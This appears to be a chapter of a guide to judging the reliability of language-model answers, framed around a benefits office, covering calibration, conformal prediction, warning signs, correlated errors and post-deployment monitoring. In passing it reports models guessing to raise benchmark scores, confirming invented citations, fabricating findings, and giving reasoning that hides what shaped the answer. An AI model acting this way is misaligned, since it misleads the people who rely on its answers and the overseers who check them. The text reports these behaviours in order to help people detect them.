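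*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For each question, the model gave an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that it was right. Fifty questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty required precise calculation, and fifty asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A model had no way of answering the other 50, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model took the test three times, and one human volunteer took it once, with internet access and one minute per question.

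The last column of this table shows the score, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), that each would have received by stating its overall accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score for always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
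| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6's confidence was very informative, with a Brier score far below what a constant figure would have earned. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than if it had said 69% every time, although staff might get some useful information from its figures by recalibrating them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than a constant. Nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and its confidence had little to do with whether it was right. It was one of the newer Google models in the test, so an office can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

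ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five of the 15 models did worse than a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25%. That comparison is a little unfair. A model that was right 69% of the time and always said so would also fail it, with 0.212, and most people would still prefer its answers to random guesses.

More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, where lower is better, and the last two scores are too close to tell apart. The questions are all multiple-choice and in English, and they cover topics, such as kiosks, that benefits claimants rarely ask about, so the ranking may not hold for an office's own questions. Staff could run a similar test if they marked enough answers, because each answer needs only a confidence score and a mark for right or wrong.

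Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses to each question in a set of mathematics problems from three small reasoning models. Stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it was high for wrong answers too. The problem remained after training that rewarded calibration. One model trained this way was right 39.1% less often on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

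### Why models guess

Many models give a definite answer even when they are unsure. Tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty reward guessing, and Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the tests developers use to compare models have this flaw.

The habit starts in the first stage of training, as the birthday example showed. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already found that it should appear even under ideal conditions. "Calibrated" here means that the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. Stated confidence is a separate matter, since a model could guess a birthday and correctly report that the guess is probably wrong.

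Developers could remove much of this guessing in later training, but the tests give them a reason not to. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, so it ranks higher on accuracy.

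Penalties for wrong answers change this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × L points from answering. That is more than zero when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing always raises the model's expected score. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing raises it only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, more than 75%. If the office wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 98% likely to be right, the penalty would have to be 49 points.

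Exam boards have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that test writers should state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when the penalty is low and decline when it is high, and testing it with several penalties shows whether it adjusts. Scored this way, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, presumably because it guessed when told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

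They also tested whether ordinary scoring discourages developers from fixing the problem. Four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the change.

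This shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those scores or would disappear if the scoring changed. Other causes are likely. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, and that later training on human feedback worsens their calibration even as accuracy improves. Such training can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every published test result to include a calibration score, which would make overconfidence visible without changing the existing scores.

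### Training models to state better confidence

Developers can also reward good confidence directly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the model's real chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2qc − c², which is highest when c equals q. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it says 70%, and only 0.40 if it says 100%. It therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. (The formula is the same as subtracting the squared error in the Brier score from 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.)

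On factual questions, training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model stated more than 70% confidence for 88.6% of its wrong answers before training and 3.9% afterwards. Training did more than lower the model's confidence on every answer, because always stating 36% would have given a Brier score of about 0.23.

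Guo and colleagues trained another version to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever that reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. A small program used the model's internal state around the marker to decide whether to look up more information. This system triggered a lookup for 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before training. Because the warning comes before the answer, the system can still look something up. At the benefits office, for example, it could search the handbook a second time.

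Wang and colleagues explain why training with rewards alone often leaves a model's stated confidence clustered at a few high values. The model learns only from the confidence figures it produces during training, and each figure's effect on training is proportional to how often the model produces it. If a model produces "30%" once in a thousand responses, training can barely make that figure more common, even on questions where it would be the best one.

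Their remedy is to show the model examples with a wide range of confidence before the rewards begin. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the share of responses that were right and its own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 40%, so right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. The training set contains equal numbers of responses at each target value, and the model copies the reasoning only from the right responses.

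The training questions were all mathematical. On eight other sets of questions, mostly general knowledge and reading, the model Qwen3-8B gave these average results:

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Examples only | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Rewards only | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Examples, then rewards | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Examples alone cut the calibration error almost by half but made discrimination worse. An office that looked only at calibration would have seen an improvement while getting worse at choosing what to check. The combination did best on both measures. On mathematics, it reached an AUROC of 0.863 and a calibration error of 0.086, which suggests that much of the benefit is lost when the questions differ from those in training. An office that buys a model with well-trained confidence should still test it on benefits questions.

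These models were also wrong far more often than the office's. When errors are rare, even a good warning produces mostly false alarms. A score that caught 80% of the office's 200 wrong answers but also flagged 10% of its 9,800 right ones would flag 1,140 answers, of which 160 (14%) would be wrong. That is still seven times the error rate in a random sample.

### Answering some questions and passing on the rest

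Staff can use confidence before an answer goes out as well as afterwards. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes every other question to a person. Luo and colleagues describe the result with two quantities:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ questions answered

If the office's system answers every question, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 2%. If it answers only when its confidence is 99% or higher, coverage falls to 90% and risk to 1%. Caseworkers then have to answer 1,000 questions a month, which takes 83 hours at 5 minutes each, and the claimants who asked them have to wait. If most of those questions are about earnings, people with jobs do most of the waiting.

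Raising the threshold usually lowers both figures, so a single pair is weak evidence of how good the confidence score is. Luo and colleagues use the area under the risk-coverage curve. To calculate it, they rank the answers from most to least confident, find the error rate among the top one, the top two, and so on down to the whole list, and average these rates. If two of five answers are wrong and they rank last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and the average is 0.13. If the wrong answers rank first, the average is 0.71. The overall error rate is 40% in both cases, but only the first ranking lets the system answer the three questions it is most confident about without a mistake.

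Luo and colleagues then trained models to improve this average directly. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one an equal penalty, and both rise steeply the higher the answer ranks in confidence. For a large batch, the penalty for an error that ranks above 90% of the other answers is about 3.3 times the penalty for one in the middle, because the system would still give the high-ranking answer after the office had set a strict threshold. They report substantially better trade-offs than those from training for accuracy or for calibration, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A developer who trained this way would still have to recalibrate the scores before anyone read them as probabilities.

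### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model's confidence isn't calibrated. Thresholds chosen by trial and error have no such guarantee for future answers.

Suppose the handbook contains three earnings limits, £120, £150 and £180, and the model gives a probability to each. For each of 99 questions whose correct limit they know, staff record a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to that limit. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, say 0.85. For a new question, the system keeps every limit with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the claimant's question gets 60% for £150, 30% for £120 and 10% for £180, the system keeps £150 and £120. Keeping more than one limit is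 a reason to ask a caseworker.

The method works because the new question's score, ranked with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. This requires exchangeability, which means that the 100 questions were equally likely to come in any order. That assumption fails if claimants start asking different kinds of question, or if staff chose the 99 because they were easy to mark.

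It can also fail when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on four sets of questions with fixed lists of answers. It used 12 combinations of two settings that operators often change for practical reasons: numerical precision, which they reduce to save memory, and temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability. The target was 90%.

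In one of the main tests, the model ran at its lowest precision and lowest temperature. When the threshold had been set under those same settings, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When it had been set under another combination of precision and temperature, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. Low temperature makes probabilities more extreme, so when a model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, the right one may get almost none and drop out of the set. A threshold set at a higher temperature doesn't account for this. The effect varied a lot between models and question sets, and some mismatches did little harm or made the sets larger than necessary.

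An office that doesn't know which settings its supplier will use can find the threshold for each likely combination and apply the highest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this restores the guarantee for every combination covered. However, it also makes the sets larger, and a set that always contains all three limits is always right but doesn't help the caseworker decide which limit applies.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all questions. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof from 2021 that no method can guarantee exact coverage in every subgroup without assuming something about the data. The office could meet its 90% target with sets that contain the right answer for 95% of routine questions but only 45% of those about earnings. To protect claimants who ask about earnings, staff can run the procedure separately on those questions,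 which means marking another 99 of them. They would have to repeat this whenever the handbook's limits or the model's settings change.

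## Warning signs in a single answer

A caseworker at the benefits office may have no confidence score for an answer, and even a good score misses errors that the model repeats every time. She can still look for warning signs, such as a citation to a paragraph that isn't in the handbook. How much a sign should worry her depends on how often it appears in wrong answers and in right ones, and on how common wrong answers are.

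### How much one sign changes the odds

Suppose a sign appears in 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Of the month's 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right, so the sign appears in 80 wrong answers and 490 right ones. About 14% of the answers with the sign are wrong (80 of 570), compared with about 1.3% of those without it (120 of 9,430).

The sign makes an error seven times as likely, but most answers that have it are still right. When the sign is absent, the chance of error falls only from 2% to 1.3%, because most wrong answers don't have it.

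The calculation is quicker with odds:

odds of error with the sign = odds before × (share of wrong answers with the sign ÷ share of right answers with it)

The ratio here is 40% ÷ 5%, or 8. It raises the odds of an error from 2:98 to 16:98, which is again a probability of 14%. Earnings answers have an error rate of 11%, so if the sign is equally informative there, it raises the odds from 11:89 to 88:89, and the answer is about as likely to be wrong as right.

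A warning sign can be valuable even if few wrong answers have it, as long as hardly any right answers do. A sign that appears in 10% of wrong answers and 0.1% of right ones is 100 times as common in wrong answers, so finding it raises the chance of error from 2% to 67%.

### Why the ratios don't simply multiply

The ratios for several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent both among wrong answers and among right ones. In that case, two signs with a ratio of 8 each multiply the odds of error by 64, which gives a 57% chance of error. A third such sign would raise it to 91%.

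One fault often produces several signs. When a model invents a source, the link doesn't open and a search for the title finds nothing. Someone who has already seen the dead link learns little from the failed search.

The ratio for the second sign should therefore count only answers that have the first. Suppose the title search fails for 60% of the wrong answers with a dead link and for 30% of the right ones. The second sign's ratio is then 2, and the chance of error rises from 14% to 25%. (Two signs can also be stronger together than multiplying suggests, if right answers often have one of them but almost never both.)

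Staff can estimate these ratios only from marked answers, and a random sample of 300 contains about six errors, far too few for a reliable estimate. Until they have found more errors, it is safer to act on the strongest sign and give little extra weight to others that could have the same cause.

### Missing and misused sources

A citation to a source that doesn't exist is a strong sign that an answer is wrong, because right answers seldom contain one, but it is rare in wrong answers too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) questioned 15 models that had no access to search. A program using GPT-5.4 as a judge classed 53.2% of 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions as correct, 45.2% as real provisions that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent. Checking only that each provision existed would have caught about 3% of the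 bad citations.

The classification seems fairly reliable, since a legal team that looked up the citations agreed with the judge's warnings in 91% of the cases it reviewed. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. The office's system searches the handbook, so it should do better than models working from memory.

An answer can also attribute an invented finding to a real source. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper contained no research on memory and no such figure. He noticed only because he was an author, and he remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel as if it has been checked.

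Precise details are a reason for doubt when a model is working from memory. Manrique and colleagues scored short answers from 0 to 1 and found that models averaged 0.24 when naming the judge in a case, compared with 0.51 when explaining the difference between two legal concepts. How closely an answer kept to the question was almost useless as a sign of correctness, with a correlation of 0.08 across 11,055 answers (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

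Illingworth asks the AI tool for the exact sentence that supports each claim, then opens the source, which takes him about two minutes. He warns that a tool can invent both the source and the quotation, so the tool's answer is only something for the reader to look up.

The office could automate part of this with a simple program that confirms, for all 10,000 answers, that the cited paragraph exists and contains the figure in the answer. The program would catch an answer of £150 if the figure in paragraph 14.3 is £120, but it would miss an answer that overlooks an exception for people under 25, and every error that comes from an outdated handbook.

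A bad citation is a reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is false. The limit may really be £150 and appear in paragraph 14.5. The caseworker should look for the correct paragraph before she tells the claimant anything different.

### Contradictions and results that look too good

A contradiction within an answer is a strong sign of error. If one sentence gives a limit as £150 and another gives it as £120, at least one figure is wrong, unless they apply to different people. Consistency is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model that starts with the wrong figure can repeat it to the end.

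When an answer contradicts something the reader knows, how much she should doubt the answer depends on how well she knows it. Suppose a caseworker remembers the rules correctly 95% of the time and always disagrees with a wrong answer. She will also disagree with 5% of right answers, so she is 20 times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one. If she disagrees with an average answer, there is a 29% chance that the system is wrong, so she has more likely misremembered. For an answer about earnings, the chance is 71%. In both cases she should open the handbook, because that takes less time than working out whom to believe.

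A result that looks too good is suspicious because true results of that kind are rare. Imagine that the office asks an AI agent whether a redesigned letter reduced overpayments, and the agent reports a 60% reduction. If one redesign in 100 really works that well, and mistakes in the analysis produce such a figure for 4% of the others, then only about a fifth of these reports are true. A reported reduction of 3% would need less scrutiny because many redesigns could plausibly achieve it. (Suspiciously high test scores for AI systems raise a similar problem.)

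The claimant can apply the same reasoning to the answer she received. If all her friends on the supplement keep their earnings to £120 a week, a limit of £150 is good news, but she should confirm it before taking the job.

### Changing the question

A caseworker can also test an answer by changing the question. Swapping the claimant's name or writing "make" instead of "earn" should not change the limit given in the answer. If the handbook has an exception for people under 25, changing the claimant's age from 30 to 24 should change the answer. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The caseworker only needs to know how the two answers should be related, not what the correct answer is.

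Models often fail such tests. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) cites studies in which models changed their judgments because of the order of the options, an irrelevant extra option or an arbitrary number in the question.

If two wordings of the same question produce £150 and £120, at least one answer is wrong. The caseworker learns less if both produce £150, because neither rewording nor repeated sampling will reveal that the handbook is outdated.

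An answer that wrongly stays the same is harder to notice, because the tester has to know which details matter. The office can run this test more easily than the claimant, because it can turn each exception in the handbook into a pair of questions that should have different answers.

### The reliance certificate

Some questions have no correct answer to look up. A claimant might ask whether a weekend job or longer hours in her current job would suit her better. For recommendations like this, Vardi and Sedoc propose a "reliance certificate", which uses four tiers of tests to record how far a model's choice between two options stays the same when the question changes.

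| Tier | What the tester does | Example: is a laptop or a tablet better for college students? | Category if the model's choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Repeats the question | The same question, ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | Rewords it without changing the decision | Reverses the options, or asks which is worse | No Warrant |
| T2 | Narrows the situation | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
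| T3 | Broadens it or moves to a related one | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

The lowest tier at which the choice changes determines the category. A recommendation that passes all four tiers receives Strong Warrant. In the main version, another model wrote eight narrower questions and eight broader or related ones for each original question.

Each category suggests a different next step. With No Warrant, the user needs another basis for the decision. With Conditional Warrant, she needs to find out which narrower situation applies to her, so a college student should say what she studies. With Basic Warrant, she can use the recommendation for the question she asked but shouldn't extend it to her younger brother.

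The certificate can also differ sharply from the model's stated confidence. Two models were asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Both reported 100% confidence but changed their choice when the question was repeated or reworded. Another model reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its choice passed every test.

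Validating the certificate was difficult because these questions had no agreed answers. Vardi and Sedoc therefore tested whether it behaved as a good measure should:

- Eighteen people compared 24 altered questions with the originals. For 23 of them, most people agreed that the change was of the intended kind.
- Subject experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions with an expected category for each. For five of six models, the certificate's categories rose significantly in the expected order. Exact matches ranged from 30% to 60%, when chance would give 25%.
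- About 20 people answered each of 100 other questions. They tended to agree more when the certificate's category was higher, significantly so for six of seven models, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59 among those six.
- For five of the seven models, the category added significantly to what the model's stated confidence already showed about how far people would agree.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it measures whether people agree, which doesn't show whether they are correct. A popular misconception could have both a strong certificate and wide human support. People can also be divided when one option is better. They split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, but two Claude models' choices received Strong Warrant. The broader T3 questions did not significantly improve the prediction of human agreement for any model, although few recommendations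 got far enough for them to matter.

A finite set of tests can also miss a situation in which the choice would change, so the certificate tends to overstate how widely a recommendation holds. Vardi and Sedoc note that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. A failure at T0 or T1 is therefore better evidence than a pass. These failures ranged from 25 of the 100 questions for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Llama 3.1 8B.

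### When several models agree

The caseworker could ask a second model about the £150. Suppose that model is also wrong about 2% of the time. If the two models' errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 of the month's 10,000 questions, so the chance of error when they agree is at most about 0.04%. If the second model instead repeats half of the first one's errors, they will agree on 9,800 answers, of which 100 are wrong, so the chance of error when they agree is about 1%.

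Disagreement is equally informative in both cases. Either way, the first model is wrong about half the time when the two disagree.

The second case, with an error correlation of about 0.49, is closer to what researchers have measured. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Although the models come from different companies, they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

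A common way to express this is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average error correlation)

These three models are worth 1.4 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their correlation was 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6.

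When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In this study, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Ambiguity can't explain similar results on questions with clearer answers. In the Colombian study, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

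More accurate models tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Accurate models rarely miss easy questions, so their remaining errors may come from misleading questions or from mistakes in text they all learned from.

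Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting, but the correlation is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events. Some of this is unavoidable, because if an event with a 30% chance happens, every sensible forecaster's estimate will turn out too low.

Panels of models can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge labels for online shopping products. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. On Colombian law, by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Voting helps when the models are similarly good and make different mistakes, but it can reduce accuracy when weak models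 outvote a strong one.

An office that wants a second opinion might do better with a different kind of model from its own. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading commercial models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But the small models were much less accurate, so many of the disagreements would be false alarms. And even very different models will probably agree on the old limit if they both read the same outdated handbook.

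### Asking the same model to confirm

Asking the model to confirm its own answer is an even weaker check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US lawsuit over an injury on a flight, two lawyers for the passenger cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research for the passenger's side, had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese*, was real, and it answered that it was. When the court demanded copies, the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had produced. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine on them in 2023.

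Schwartz was right to ask whether the case was real, but he asked ChatGPT, which had produced the citation. If an invented case is plausible enough for a model to cite, the model will often confirm it too. The airline's lawyers ran an external check by searching for the decision themselves. The text of *Varghese* also contained a warning sign that a reader could notice without a database. It began as a lawsuit over a death and turned into a different person's complaint that an airline had not let him board.

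Suppose the office's model confirms 99% of its right answers when someone asks "Are you sure?", and 90% of its wrong ones. A confirmation then lowers the chance of error from 2% to 1.8%, while a withdrawal raises it to 17%. Withdrawals are therefore worth following up, although some models also abandon right answers when a user seems doubtful.

A different model is a better judge, but it can also accept wrong answers that match its own. When Kim and colleagues used models' own answers to mark other models' work, this led each judge to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

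Many current models can search the web when a user asks them to confirm something. If the model links to a page, the user can open it and use it as an external check. A user who relies only on the model's statement that it has checked is still trusting the model.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer, but this reasoning may not show how they reached it. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One test is to put a hint in the question, see whether the answer moves towards it, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Studies of this kind, including one by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023, have found that models can follow a hint without mentioning it in their explanation.

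Models also give unreliable accounts of what would have changed their answers, according to a 2025 study by Harry Mayne and colleagues that Vardi and Sedoc cite. A caseworker who wants to know whether a claimant's age affected the answer should change the age and ask again, because the model's account of whether age mattered is much weaker evidence.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful, because a reader can check the steps without knowing whether the model followed them. If the model writes that wages of £140 are below the limit of £150, a caseworker can look up the limit and compare the numbers. A reader who finds a false step has good reason to doubt the conclusion, though sensible-sounding reasoning is little reason to accept it.

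### Which supporting material helps people catch errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of material that a system could show beside an answer. They gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, about 30% of them deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

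The last two rows of this table follow from the acceptance and accuracy figures, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
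| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

People who read the explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, and they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups and the explanation was fastest, so someone who compared only accuracy and speed might choose the explanation.

The study's design probably made the explanations seem more harmful than they have to be. The model was instructed to justify each answer, but participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An explanation that gave the case for and against the answer might do less harm. Participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result.

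At the office's 2% error rate and with the same percentages, reviewers with paragraphs would catch about 160 of the month's 200 errors and wrongly reject nearly 1,600 right answers. Reviewers with explanations would catch 80 errors and wrongly reject about 200 right answers. People may be less alert when errors are this rare, so both groups could do worse in practice. Still, the paragraphs seem the better choice where a missed error costs a claimant hundreds of pounds and a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve.

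The type of answer also matters. For simple facts such as a location, Irons and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. A caseworker confirming an earnings limit probably needs only paragraph 14.3, but if the answer combines several rules and exceptions, she should have the whole chapter open.

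## Monitoring a system for change after it is in use

The office's 2% error rate comes from a trial of one version of the system, with the questions people were asking at the time and the handbook then in force. If any of these has changed, the 2% may no longer apply, and a caseworker is unlikely to notice this from one answer, however closely they study it. Monitoring, which means repeatedly measuring a system in use, is a way to find out whether the error rate has changed.

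### What can make a track record obsolete

The supplier may replace the model without telling anyone, and a colleague may reword the model's standing instructions or change the program that searches the handbook. A fault in the software that runs the model on the supplier's computers can also make answers worse, even if the model has not changed.

The overall error rate can also change when the system stays the same. Suppose claimants ask 10,000 questions a month, and new rules on part-time work raise the number about earnings from 1,000 to 3,000. The other 7,000 are routine. If the error rates stay at 11% for earnings questions and 1% for routine ones, there will be 330 plus 70 wrong answers, and the overall error rate will double from 2% to 4%.

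A new handbook can have a more abrupt effect. If a new edition replaces the March edition in April and the system still has the old one, its answers about any limit that has changed immediately become wrong.

### What each measurement can and cannot see

Staff can write 200 questions with known answers and have the system answer them every night. Because the questions stay the same, a worse score can't be due to harder questions. But the set covers only what staff thought to ask, and if its answers come from the March handbook, a system that still gives those answers will keep getting full marks after the handbook changes in April. The set also becomes less informative if staff correct every failure on it but leave similar failures elsewhere.

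Random checks of live answers can detect any change that produces more errors, provided reviewers use the current handbook. But detection is slow, because 100 answers contain only two errors on average.

Software can compute statistics on all 10,000 questions, because this doesn't require marking the answers. It might track the share of questions on each topic, their length and language, and how often the search finds no matching passage. A jump in earnings questions from 10% to 30% of the total would be obvious within days. That would be a reason to check the answers, but not evidence that they are wrong, because the change might be harmless, like a rush of questions about opening hours before Christmas.

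| Change | Fixed questions | Random checks of live answers | Statistics on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes, if it affects those questions | Yes, after enough errors | No |
| Reworded instructions or altered search | Yes, if the test runs through the whole system | Yes, after enough errors | Only if staff track failed searches |
| Intermittent serving fault | Only if test questions reach the faulty computers | Yes, if it causes enough errors | No |
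| New kinds of question | No | Yes, after enough errors | Yes |
| Changed handbook | Only if staff update the expected answers | Yes, if reviewers use the new edition | Only if people start asking about the change |

Repeatedly sending the same one-letter prompt is a much cheaper way to notice that a supplier has changed something. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer particular models to other people's software. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the first piece of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only shifts far outside the endpoint's usual variation. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions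 every hour.

In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. The researchers had no independent record of what had happened. They asked four companies about some of the earlier cases. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

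Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes in a model without access to its output probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace disclosed these probabilities. They looked for very short inputs for which two continuations are almost exactly tied, so that a model on its least random setting sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which only one continuation appears. To find such inputs, they sent each candidate three times and kept those that gave more than one result.

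Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed lasting changes on eight. One matched a public notice from the company Together AI, which had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one on 29 January. A customer who hadn't read the notice would have been using another model under the old name.

Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers got better or worse. If the tie breaks, the office should run its 200 questions that day instead of waiting for the random checks to find errors.

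### A cumulative-sum chart

Suppose staff check 100 random answers a week to see whether the error rate has risen from 2% to 4%. One week's count is weak evidence. They should expect four errors if the rate is now 4%, but they would also see four or more in 14% of weeks if it were still 2%.

A cumulative-sum chart, which hospitals use to monitor surgeons, combines the evidence from successive checks. Each result gets a score for how much better it fits the higher rate than the lower one. With the formulas in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, the scores are:

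error: ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = +0.693

correct answer: ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) = −0.0206

Staff keep a running total of the scores, reset it to zero whenever it goes negative, and investigate when it reaches 3. It takes 34 correct answers to cancel one error. At a 2% error rate, errors are 50 checks apart on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. The total tends to climb if the rate is 4%, because errors are then only 25 checks apart on average.

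Here is how an alarm might come about, with every answer not listed being correct:

| Check with an error | Total just after it |
|---|---|
| 10th | 0.69 |
| 25th | 1.10 |
| 31st | 1.69 |
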